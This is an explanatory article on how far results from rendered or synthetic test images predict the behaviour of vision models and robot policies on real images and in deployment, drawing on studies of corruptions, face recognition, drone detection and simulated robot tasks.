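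The study by Taori and colleagues doesn't directly concern rendered scenes, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence against artificial test images in general. Taori and colleagues define a synthetic shift as a modification of existing images, and the ones they tested were corruptions, changes of artistic style and adversarial attacks. Their natural shifts included ObjectNet, which was the test most like a rendered attribute shift because its makers deliberately varied viewpoint, rotation and background.

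*The Many Faces of Robustness*, published the same year, introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Taori and colleagues found that a classifier trained on heavily altered photographs (DeepAugment with AugMix) had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this set. Training on altered photographs can therefore help a good deal with some natural shifts, even if it does almost nothing for ImageNetV2. This may be because paintings differ from photographs mainly in texture and colour, which the alterations also disturb, while the photographs in ImageNetV2 don't differ from the originals in any such obvious way.

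Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result for corruptions in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes photographs altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

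| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall correlation is strong, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that comparing models does not require collecting photographs in bad weather. The results for individual conditions give this broad conclusion less support. Artificial fog predicted results in real fog poorly, and artificial frost seemed to do better. The paper lists 26 combinations of network parts for Cityscapes, and with that many models a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.65. Frost's advantage over fog may therefore be due to chance, but the data also don't establish that artificial fog has any predictive value. The weak result for night is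 less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Taori and colleagues, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores without adjusting for how well each model did on clean images. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on clean photographs, and each loses 20 points to artificial corruption and 30 to real bad weather. The corrupted scores would predict the bad-weather scores perfectly, but so would the clean scores, so the corruptions would add no information. The 2025 study is therefore good evidence that the ranking of segmentation models carries over, at least roughly, but it does not show that corruptions reveal more about performance in bad weather than an ordinary test does.

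*DispBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate depth from a pair of images, cites the segmentation result and says it is safe to assume the same holds for optical flow, the task of tracking how each pixel moves between frames. It has no real bad-weather photographs to check this with. The assumption doesn't seem safe, since the correlation varied so much between snow and fog within a single task.

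### Which training methods help

Artificial images have also been an unreliable guide to which training method makes a classifier most robust. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets are tightly controlled: dSprites, Shapes3D, the smaller version of NORB, and MPI3D, which shows simple objects on a robotic arm. The other two were collected in real-world settings. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from five hospitals and is used for tumour detection, and iWildCam contains pictures from wildlife cameras.

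When some attribute values were missing from training, pretraining on ImageNet worked best on the controlled datasets. On the tissue slides, altering the training images worked better than pretraining, as did DANN, which penalizes a network for encoding which hospital a slide came from. On the wildlife pictures, changing the type of network worked best. Results on the controlled datasets alone would therefore not have identified the best method for either the slides or the wildlife pictures.

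Randomly changing the colours of the training images gave an even sharper contrast. Wiles and colleagues call it essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where colour is the nuisance attribute, but it reduced accuracy on the tissue slides. They explain that an alteration helps if it imitates a way the images really vary, and otherwise wastes some of the network's capacity. Hospitals do stain their slides differently, so one might have expected colour changes to help there too. Random colour changes may not resemble differences in staining, or they may remove colours that help to identify a tumour, but the experiment doesn't show which.

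These results do not isolate the difference between artificial and real images. Wiles and colleagues label all four controlled datasets synthetic, but NORB and MPI3D consist of photographs, so the comparison is between controlled and uncontrolled images. Most methods also used a small network (ResNet18) on the controlled datasets and a larger one (ResNet50) on the field collections. The nuisance attribute was usually colour in the controlled sets, whereas in the slides it was the hospital, which combines the staining, the equipment and the patients.

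One result does separate the computer-drawn images from the photographs. Turning some training images into negatives helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, NORB and iWildCam. This was only one of the alterations tested, though, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

The choice of attribute can matter just as much within a single dataset. When Wiles and colleagues used dSprites to test methods on naming the shape, with some colours missing from training, some methods did better than others. When the task was to name the colour, with some shapes missing, every method was almost perfect. Since swapping the attributes can remove the differences between methods, there is little reason to expect a ranking based on coloured shapes to hold for images of tumours.

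Broad advice seems to carry over better than exact rankings. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, found that pretraining helped on both controlled and field collections. It may therefore be reasonable to try pretraining first on a new problem, but not to assume it will be the best method there because it was the best on dSprites.

### Whether the same weakness appears in photographs

A rendered test usually aims to show that a model has a particular weakness, so the most direct check is to look for that weakness in photographs. Li and colleagues tried this for one of their findings on Super-CLEVR. They had found that mDETR was sensitive to unnecessary detail in questions, such as asking for the colour of "the large bus behind the cyan car" when there is only one bus, while the models that work through a question step by step (NSCL, NSVQA and P-NSVQA) were hardly affected.

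The check used GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, and measured how much accuracy each model lost as unnecessary detail was gradually removed from the questions. The closest equivalent on rendered scenes is to train a model on questions with as much unnecessary detail as possible and test it on questions with none.

| Model | Accuracy on GQA, original questions | Points lost on GQA | Relative drop on GQA | Points lost on rendered scenes |
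|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDETR | 61.7% | 14.6 | 23.6% | 24.1 |
| NSCL | 56.1% | 2.6 | 4.6% | 0.8 |
| NSVQA | 39.6% | 7.0 | 17.7% | 0.1 |
| P-NSVQA | 39.7% | 5.8 | 14.6% | 0.3 |

mDETR lost the most on both kinds of image, so its weakness did carry over. The robustness of the other models carried over less well. NSVQA lost practically nothing on rendered scenes but 7 points on photographs. Because it was right on fewer than 40% of the original questions, those 7 points are a relative drop of about 18%, not far below mDETR's 24%. Only NSCL stayed clearly more robust than mDETR by either measure.

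The accuracy ranking did not carry over from Super-CLEVR to GQA. On the default version of Super-CLEVR, P-NSVQA came first, followed by NSVQA, NSCL and mDETR. On GQA's original questions, mDETR was the most accurate, with NSCL second and the other two far behind. A likely reason is that NSVQA and P-NSVQA start by listing every object in the scene, which is much harder in photographs of everyday life than in scenes with 21 kinds of vehicle. Robustness still affected which model was best, because once all the unnecessary detail was removed from the questions, mDETR's accuracy fell to about 47%, while NSCL's was still about 54%.

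Li and colleagues describe the check as a proof of concept. They changed the wording of the questions but not the photographs, so they did not test whether rare colours, new pairings of colour and vehicle, or altered textures harm performance on photographs as much as on rendered scenes.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, did check this for visual attributes. Their software renders detailed indoor scenes from more than 8,000 3D models. For each of five factors, they made 200 to 500 short videos in which only that factor changes for one target object. They then ran models that find or outline objects named in text. Like image classifiers, these models have to recognise the object.

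The models did worse as doors, drawers and laptops opened. They did better as the light increased to a medium brightness, but more light beyond that made no difference. Accuracy fell steeply once less than half of the object was visible. It was highest at a moderate zoom. The models generally did better when the camera looked down at the object, perhaps because people usually photograph objects from above.

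Ge and colleagues then collected a smaller set of real images for each factor, repeated the test, and reported the same trends as in the rendered scenes. This is the most direct evidence so far that a failure found by changing one visual attribute of a rendered scene also occurs in photographs. Some of the trends were predictable, because darkness and obstruction also make objects harder for people to recognise. The effect of opening a drawer is more informative, because an open drawer is no harder to see. Ge and colleagues suggest that most of the articulated objects in the models' training images were closed.

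Rendered and real images can agree on the trend for each factor but still rank the factors differently by how much harm they do. The ranking depends on how wide a range the tester chooses for each factor, as with camera distance in MAPS. A fair test would have to measure each factor's range in the photographs and render the scenes over the same range. For now, there is much less evidence on whether the ranking carries over than on whether individual failures do.

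### Scores and rankings of models

Absolute scores have rarely carried over, and they haven't changed in a consistent direction. Three object-detection models had average precisions of 41 to 45 out of 100 on the scenes of Ge and colleagues, compared with 61 to 63 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. *What's in Common?* (2025) also found artificial images generally harder for models that take both images and text. Its artificial scenes included unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and unusual proportions, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. The gap was smaller for the weaker models, possibly because they had less accuracy to lose.

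Model rankings have carried over better. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compared models' descriptions of street scenes with those of human annotators. The models agreed with people less often on photorealistic synthetic scenes than on photographs, but ranked in the same order on both. Ge and colleagues also report that rankings on their scenes closely match those on real benchmarks, and call the scenes a faithful proxy. But they compared only two or three models on each task, and three models would end up in the same order by chance one time in six. Two of the three models for finding objects also swapped places. GLIP led RAM by 0.1 points on the rendered scenes and trailed it by 0.6 on COCO, so the two were practically tied on both.

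Even within a single study, models can rank the same on artificial and real images in one case and differently in another. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, asked whether developers could use generated images to choose a model for drones. In one case, models had to find debris on roads. An image generator added the debris to real drone pictures, and people checked the results and marked the debris by hand. In the other case, Zhi and colleagues compared how well four detectors found vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles in pictures from a different generator and in VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. The road-debris scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of debris found with the share of detections that were correct. The VisDrone scores are average precisions. Both run from 0 to 100.

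| Case | Model | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| VisDrone | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| VisDrone | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| VisDrone | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| VisDrone | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

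All the road-debris scores were lower on generated images, but the order of the models stayed the same. Zhi and colleagues checked how much the order depended on the particular images by drawing 10,000 random samples from each set, and Gemini came first in every sample. The order of the other three is less certain because none of the differences between them was clear in both sets. The models also made different mistakes on the generated images. Rex-Omni's false detections rose from about 2 per image to about 10, so a developer relying on those images could have been misled about what to fix.

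On the VisDrone categories, all four detectors scored higher on generated images than on photographs. Faster R-CNN fell from first place to last, while the other three kept their order. Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty for this case, and the four detectors' scores on photographs are within about 2 points of each other, so Faster R-CNN's lead there may be partly chance. Its last place on generated images is harder to attribute to chance, because it was almost 5 points behind the next detector and almost 13 behind the best.

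Research on face recognition has compared many more models and test sets. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 12 sets of artificial faces and 7 standard sets of real ones. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. For each artificial set, the researchers measured how closely the ranking of the models matched their ranking on the real sets, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over four measures of error, the correlation was 0.87 for the two best artificial sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face. It was −0.52 for the worst, ControlFace10k, so models that did well on that set tended to do badly on real faces.

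ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE, which had a correlation of only 0.03, were the two sets designed for testing. The best two came from work on training data. By a standard statistical measure, the images in CemiFace were closer to real faces than those in Vec2Face, but CemiFace's rank correlation was only 0.65. Sets extremely far from real faces all did poorly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that some similarity to real faces is necessary for a good ranking but not sufficient.

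### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how far apart the models were to begin with. Suppose model A beats model B by $g$ points on photographs. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in their scores when the tester switches to artificial images. The artificial images reverse the order if

$$\Delta_B - \Delta_A > g$$

In the road-debris case, Gemini led Qwen3-VL by 20 points on real images, and the lead grew on generated images because Qwen3-VL's score fell slightly more. In the VisDrone case, Faster R-CNN led RF-DETR by only 1.3 points on real images. Switching to generated images raised Faster R-CNN's score by 6 points and RF-DETR's by 20, which put RF-DETR well ahead. An artificial test set that separates a very good model from a poor one may therefore be useless for choosing between two good ones, which developers often have to do.

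The formula also shows that a general change in difficulty doesn't alter the rankings if it affects all models equally. Rankings change when the artificial images suit some models better than others, and object size is one plausible cause. Zhi and colleagues compared the generated pictures from the VisDrone case with real drone pictures of the same five kinds of scene, such as illegal parking and water rescue. For each kind, they set the size threshold for a small object so that a quarter of the real objects fell below it. Only about 1% of the objects in the generated parking scenes were that small, and 0.35% in the water-rescue scenes.

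A lack of small objects could easily change a ranking. In Yung and colleagues' test with pasted objects, one version of ResNet-50 was better at small objects and another at large ones, so their ranking depends on the mix of sizes. Faster R-CNN might similarly have lost an advantage on small objects, but this is a guess, because Zhi and colleagues did not report the detectors' scores by object size. They also warn against treating the differences between the image sets as the cause of the change in ranking.

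The number and kind of objects in each picture differed too. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real parking scenes and in none of the generated ones. The real parking scenes also contained more objects, while the generated scenes of street vending and fires were more crowded than the real ones. In the road-debris case, where the ranking was the same on real and generated pictures, both sets averaged about 5.5 pieces of debris per picture. This is only weak evidence that object density affects whether rankings carry over, because the two cases also used different tasks, models and image generators.

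A tester can reduce these differences in rendered scenes by using the scene description, which records the size and number of the objects, to match them to a sample of real photographs before rendering. If the test set already exists, the tester can reweight the results by object size, but only if the set contains enough small objects to measure accuracy on them. The generated parking and rescue scenes contained too few small objects for this.

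The choice of models can also make an artificial test set look better than it is. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared error rates on SynMulti-PIE with those on real faces, the ordinary correlation was 0.85, but the rank correlation was −0.10. This can happen when a few very weak models do badly on both sets, which produces a high ordinary correlation even though the artificial set puts the remaining models in the wrong order. Agnihotri and colleagues reported ordinary correlations for segmentation models that ranged from a 2015 network to much newer ones, so their figure of 0.759 may overstate how well corruptions separate the best models.

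Some models may also have an advantage because they trained on similar artificial images. Seven of the 24 face-recognition models had trained entirely on artificial faces. If such models do unusually well on artificial test faces, they will rank higher without being better on real ones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues included them because their study is about replacing real faces altogether. A developer comparing ordinary models might get a different correlation.

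Real test sets also rank models somewhat differently from one another. The seven real face sets, for example, emphasise different difficulties, such as large differences in age or faces seen from the side. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore judged the artificial sets by whether they disagreed with the real sets more than the real sets disagreed among themselves. MorphFace and Vec2Face passed this test. The same test would have been useful for VisDrone, but that comparison used only one real collection. Without a second set of real drone photographs, nobody can tell how much of the change in ranking came from using generated images and how much would have occurred between any two collections.

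## What a result on rendered scenes says about a deployed system

A developer might test a classifier on rendered scenes to predict how it will behave in a product, such as a machine that sorts parcels by shape. The developer can usually conclude more about the product from a bad result than from a good one.

### Two inferences

If the classifier recognises red boxes but makes many errors when the tester turns them blue, the argument from this failure to the product has four steps:

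1. In the rendered scenes, only the colour changed, and the classifier made more errors.
2. So it relies on colour when it names shapes.
3. It also relies on colour in pictures from the product's own camera.
4. Colours vary in use, so the product will make errors when they do.

If accuracy stays the same, the argument from success looks similar:

1. In the rendered scenes, the tester changed several attributes, and accuracy stayed the same.
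2. So the classifier recognises shapes without relying on those attributes.
3. It does the same with pictures from the product's camera.
4. Nothing else that varies in use affects it, so the product will keep its accuracy.

In the argument from failure, the tester can fairly safely infer from more errors that the classifier relies on colour. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, one matched pair can prove that recolouring a box changes its answer. The tester still needs many pairs to measure how often this happens, and has to check whether recolouring has side effects, such as making a gray box stand out less from a gray floor.

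It is more doubtful whether the result holds for the product's own pictures. Ge and colleagues found the same trends in rendered and real indoor scenes, but few other studies have checked this for visual attributes. The developer can find out whether colours vary in use. A factory that handles only red parts can use a classifier that relies on red. The product may also have other protection, such as a barcode reader or a person who checks uncertain cases.

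A tester can show that the classifier has a weakness by finding some scenes in which colour changes the answer, but showing that the product will keep its accuracy would require ruling out every attribute, and every combination of attributes, that could matter in use. A good result can still be evidence against a particular weakness. If changing the colour never changes the answer in 10,000 matched pairs, colour probably has almost no effect in scenes like those.

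### A program written for CLEVR

A program written by hand for CLEVR could match each patch of colour to one of the dataset's eight colours, tell the three shapes apart by their outlines, and use highlights to distinguish metal from rubber. It might score 100% on standard CLEVR and on every matched pair. It would also pass CoGenT, since it has no training data that could teach it that cubes are never red, but it could not usefully classify a photograph of a banana.

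Johnson and colleagues had this kind of program in mind when they advised against relying on CLEVR alone. They also mention SHRDLU, an early program that moved objects around a simple scene on request, as one of the first demonstrations of how brittle hand-coded understanding can be.

The solver's score on rendered scenes does not predict how well it would work on images from the product's camera. The same can be true of a trained network, because training on CLEVR may produce rules that are almost as narrow as the solver's, and the network's score would not reveal this. The problem is smaller for a frozen model trained on varied photographs, because its rules were not fitted to CLEVR's blocks.

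Johnson and colleagues also designed the images so that outside knowledge could not help a model answer the questions. This makes errors easier to interpret, but it also means a perfect score is no evidence that the model has knowledge a product may need, for example that a crushed box is still a box.

### A classifier trained only on photographs

A classifier trained on photographs might fail on a rendered blue box because renders differ from its training images, rather than because the box is blue. To separate the two causes, the tester also measures accuracy on unshifted renders, in which the objects have their usual colours.

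Let $a_{\text{photo}}$ be the accuracy on photographs, $a_0$ the accuracy on unshifted renders and $a_1$ the accuracy on the same renders with new colours. The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$a_{\text{photo}} - a_1 = (a_{\text{photo}} - a_0) + (a_0 - a_1)$$

The first bracket is the loss from switching to rendered images, and the second is the loss from changing the colour. The table gives invented results for two classifiers.

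| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 92% |
| Renders, usual colours | 43% | 88% |
| Renders, new colours | 40% | 40% |
| Loss from rendering | 49 points | 4 points |
| Loss from colour | 3 points | 48 points |

Only B's result is good evidence of a problem with colour. A tester who skipped the middle test would think both classifiers had the same problem.

A's result doesn't rule out that it relies on colour, however. A already misclassifies most of the unshifted renders, so a colour change can make few additional answers wrong. The test can also overstate reliance on colour. On unfamiliar images, a classifier's scores for its top two categories may be so close that any small edit changes the answer, although the same edit would make no difference in a photograph. The tester can check for this by making an equally large change somewhere unimportant, such as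 recolouring the floor. The colour test is generally most informative when accuracy on unshifted renders is close to accuracy on photographs.

Training a new output layer on rendered images would raise A's accuracy, but any failure might then come from the new layer. EditCLEVR's trained probes had the same problem.

### An attribute the generator never had

Every object in CLEVR is metal or rubber, so no CLEVR result shows how well the parcel sorter will classify a clear plastic bottle.

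Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, propose a measure of such gaps. Their paper concerns tests for language models, but the measure applies to any test set whose makers can list what it should contain:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - q_i\right)$$

Here $C$ is the coverage, $N$ is the number of groups that should appear, and $q_i$ is a penalty for group $i$. The penalty is largest when the test set has no examples of the group and shrinks as the number of examples approaches a chosen minimum.

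CLEVR covers all 96 of its own kinds of object. If clear plastic is added as a third material, there are 144 kinds, of which 48 never appear. With a penalty of 1 for each absent kind, coverage of the same images falls to 67%. Coverage can therefore reveal gaps only among attributes that someone thought to list. To make their own list, Truong and colleagues asked social workers who use the system being tested.

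Benchmarks much closer to a real use also leave things out, sometimes for good reasons. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Blender to imitate a fixed outdoor camera and tested whether vision-language models could detect a person and name the person's action. It placed the person 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from the camera and varied the viewing angle and the time of day. At 23 metres the camera records about 44 pixels per metre, so someone 1.8 metres tall is about 80 pixels high.

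Each scene contains one person, in a desert, in an open field or on a ship wharf. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that real cameras often record several people at once, but a second person might hide the first and make the cause of an error unclear. A model that does well on these scenes could still fail on images of crowds.

At night, a person may be in the scene but too dark for anyone to notice, so the evaluation also needed a rule for what counts as a failure. People judged whether they could make out the person in a sample of 2,000 night images, and a program trained on these judgements labelled the rest. Without these labels, the models might have been marked wrong for missing someone whom no human guard would have seen.

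### From benchmark accuracy to accuracy in use

One calculation links a benchmark to a product. It's the weighted sum that gives accuracy under any set of test frequencies, with frequencies from the place of use:

$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_v p_{\text{use}}(v)\,\text{acc}(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the values of an attribute. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time on seven colours and 60% of the time on the eighth. On a benchmark where all eight are equally common, its accuracy is

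$$\frac{7 \times 95\% + 60\%}{8} = 90.6\%$$

If the eighth colour makes up 40% of the parcels in use, the estimate is

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 81\%$$

The error rate has doubled, from 9.4% to 19%, although the classifier is the same. The estimate depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

- **Each colour is as easy to handle in real pictures as in rendered ones.** If real pictures cost the classifier another ten points on every colour, its accuracy in use is 71%.
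- **Other attributes have the same mix within each colour.** The 60% might be an average of 80% on large parcels and 40% on small ones. If nine in ten parcels of that colour are small in use, accuracy on the colour falls to 44% and the total to about 75%.
- **The frequencies are right and stay right.** Every ten-point rise in the share of the eighth colour lowers the total by 3.5 points, so a new customer who ships everything in that colour could make the estimate useless.
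- **The list of colours is complete.** If 5% of parcels are striped, and nobody has tested striped parcels, the total could be anywhere from 77% to 82%.
- **The accuracies are precise enough.** If the 60% comes from 50 images, its standard error is about 7 points, which adds nearly 3 points of uncertainty to the total.

A classifier with a perfect score can still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so a tester who sees no errors in 3,000 independent images can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

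That limit holds only for images drawn the way the benchmark draws them. If frequencies alone differ in use, the limit becomes

$$\text{error rate in use} \le \frac{3}{n} \times \max_v \frac{p_{\text{use}}(v)}{p_{\text{bench}}(v)}$$

The eighth colour makes up 12.5% of the benchmark but 40% of the parcels, a ratio of 3.2, so the limit rises to 0.32%. The formula gives no limit for a value that never occurs in the benchmark, such as clear plastic, because the denominator is zero.

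### Robot policies tested one factor at a time

Some of the best evidence from systems closer to deployment comes from robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers test these policies in the same way as image classifiers, although a policy can fail by moving badly even when it recognises everything.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a tin of soup, while changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives the share of tasks that three of the policies completed. Two of the three are versions of the same policy, with and without a camera on the robot's wrist.

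| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

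All three policies complete at least 94% of the original tasks, so the later failures can't be due to unfamiliar rendering. The test of the photo-trained classifier lacked this control.

The wording results show how the argument from success can fail at its second step. OpenVLA-OFT performed fairly well with reworded instructions partly because it made little use of them, so this success does not show that it could interpret them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, the success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero because the policy tended to carry on with its original task.

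A tester can guard against this by including changes that should alter the answer. For a shape classifier, that means replacing some cubes with spheres as well as recolouring others.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera on, three policies still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. They conclude that much of the robustness to lighting came from the wrist camera's close view. A developer who left out that camera could not rely on the same robustness.

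Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that completes 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the changed ones, including 96.2% of those with a new starting position. Viewpoint changes and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it.

An overall score like 87.8% weights each factor by its share of the 10,030 test cases, as *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains. In *DIVA*'s figures, which differ slightly from those above, OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% overall. The same figures give 91% for a robot that meets only changes of lighting and background, equally often, and 44% for one that meets only changes of viewpoint and starting position.

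*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this kind of calculation. It tested a separately trained copy of OpenVLA-OFT on 2,395 LIBERO-Plus cases with a different mix of factors. Reweighting the published scores to that mix predicted 80.65%, within two points of the measured 82.3%. Both figures come from simulation, so the check doesn't test whether simulated accuracy carries over to a real robot.

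Single-factor tests also can't show what happens when several factors change together. Fei and colleagues define a gap that compares the result for two changes with what independent effects would produce. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. Their gap is zero when

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

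A new viewpoint might lower a classifier's success rate from 95% to 60%, and new lighting might lower it from 95% to 80%. If the two effects are independent, the rate with both changes would be about 51%. A lower rate would mean that the changes make each other worse, and only a test of both together can show this.

### A colour change on a real robot

The seven factors in LIBERO-Plus do not include object colour, so even a perfect score would not show whether a policy can handle recoloured objects. Kim and colleagues tested this on two real robots.

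One robot was trained on four tasks, such as putting a slipper on a shelf or a cup on a teacup, from 100 recorded demonstrations, all with black objects. It succeeded in 21 of 40 trials (52.5%) with black objects and in none of 40 trials with red, blue, green, white and other colours, although colour had nothing to do with the tasks. By the same rule as for zero errors, its true success rate with new colours is probably below about 7.5%.

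Kim and colleagues then used a video generator to recolour the objects in the demonstrations and trained another policy on the original and recoloured versions. This policy succeeded in 47.5% of the trials with new colours, so the earlier failures must have come mainly from how the first policy responded to the objects' appearance, not from the objects being too slippery or heavy for the robot.

The other robot's result is weaker evidence about colour. After learning to pick up a red cube, it succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. When Kim and colleagues asked for a blue cube, it failed in all 21. But they had also changed the instruction and added a red cube to the table, so the policy may have failed to follow the new instruction. Kim and colleagues describe both experiments as changing only the objects' colours, which is accurate for the four-task robot but not for this one.

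The 0 out of 40 result shows that a colour change alone can make a real system fail, but not that most robots have this weakness, because a policy trained only on black objects has no examples from which to learn that colour doesn't matter.

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) found much less sensitivity in policies trained on 16,000 simulated demonstrations of 80 tasks, with varied instructions and surroundings. They changed the lighting, blurred or shifted the images, altered the furniture's textures and replaced objects with unfamiliar ones. Average success never fell by more than one point for any of these types of change, and it rose by 3 or 4 points when the lighting or image quality changed, though the rise may partly be chance. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 6 to 8 points, and placing extra objects in the robot's way lowered it by 9 to 13.

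The same study shows why a benchmark's definition of success matters. In crowded scenes, the best policy completed 61% of its tasks, but only 48% without knocking something over or pressing hard against the furniture. About a fifth of its successes would therefore be unacceptable in a home.

### When regulators accept simulated tests

Regulators already have to decide when simulated tests count as evidence, most clearly for automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU for uses such as shuttle services in a predefined area and automated parking. It is still in force, with amendments up to March 2026.

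Manufacturers may support their case with results from a "virtual toolchain" (the models and software in a simulation), but authorities have to assess those results against set criteria. Part of the third annex to the European Commission's regulation covers the credibility of these toolchains and the documents manufacturers must supply about them. According to *Digital Twin Qualification*, a page from Validas, a company in this field, the models must represent real conditions reliably and accurately, and the necessary steps include checking the code and the calculations. Siemens, in an article on a similar framework, describes the aim as finding out how far the results transfer to real-world performance.

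A credibility assessment therefore addresses whether results on simulated images carry over to real ones. It can't show that the simulated scenes include everything a vehicle will meet. To address that, the regulation requires the manufacturer to define the conditions under which the vehicle is meant to operate and to describe how it selected its test scenarios. These include ordinary traffic, equipment failures and rare situations, such as a low sun that dazzles the cameras. The regulation also provides for reporting on safety in service after approval, because even well-chosen scenarios can miss something.

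Other vehicle law also sets conditions on simulated tests. An annex to the EU's general rules on vehicle approval, *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, requires a description of a virtual test's purpose, boundary conditions and assumptions, and a model that reflects the complexity of the part under test. A UN regulation on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex) has a section on the credibility of virtual toolchains, even though a human driver remains responsible for the vehicle. UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a draft for planned UN rules on automated driving, contains similar provisions.

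These rules apply only to vehicles, but a developer could hold a rendered benchmark for image classifiers to the same standard. The developer would state which attributes the benchmark varies and over what range, and show that results on a sample of its scenes agree with results on real scenes.

### Which tests to run, and in what order

A controlled test on rendered scenes is a sensible start for the parcel sorter because it's cheap and can identify a cause of errors. The tester first checks that the classifier does well on unshifted renders, then changes one attribute at a time in matched pairs. The tester should also change the shape in some pairs to check that the classifier responds when it should.

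If a colour change causes errors in rendered scenes, the next step is to test real objects. The tester can wrap 200 parcels in one colour and then in another, photographing them each time at the same spot on the conveyor belt and under the same lights. If the errors reappear, the developer has good evidence that the product relies on colour. If they don't, the problem probably lies in the rendered images, and retraining the classifier might be wasted effort.

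Neither test shows how often the weakness matters, so the developer also needs data from where the classifier is used. A random sample of 1,000 pictures from the conveyor belt would give the share of each colour to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to roughly estimate accuracy with the weighted sum. Once people have labelled the pictures, the developer can also measure accuracy directly and compare it with that estimate. Customer complaints cannot replace a random sample, because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

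A classifier that does well on rendered scenes should still be tested on field data, because the random sample may contain clear bottles, striped parcels or crushed boxes that the generator never included. If the classifier often gets these wrong, the tester can add them to the generator and use new matched pairs to find which property causes the errors.
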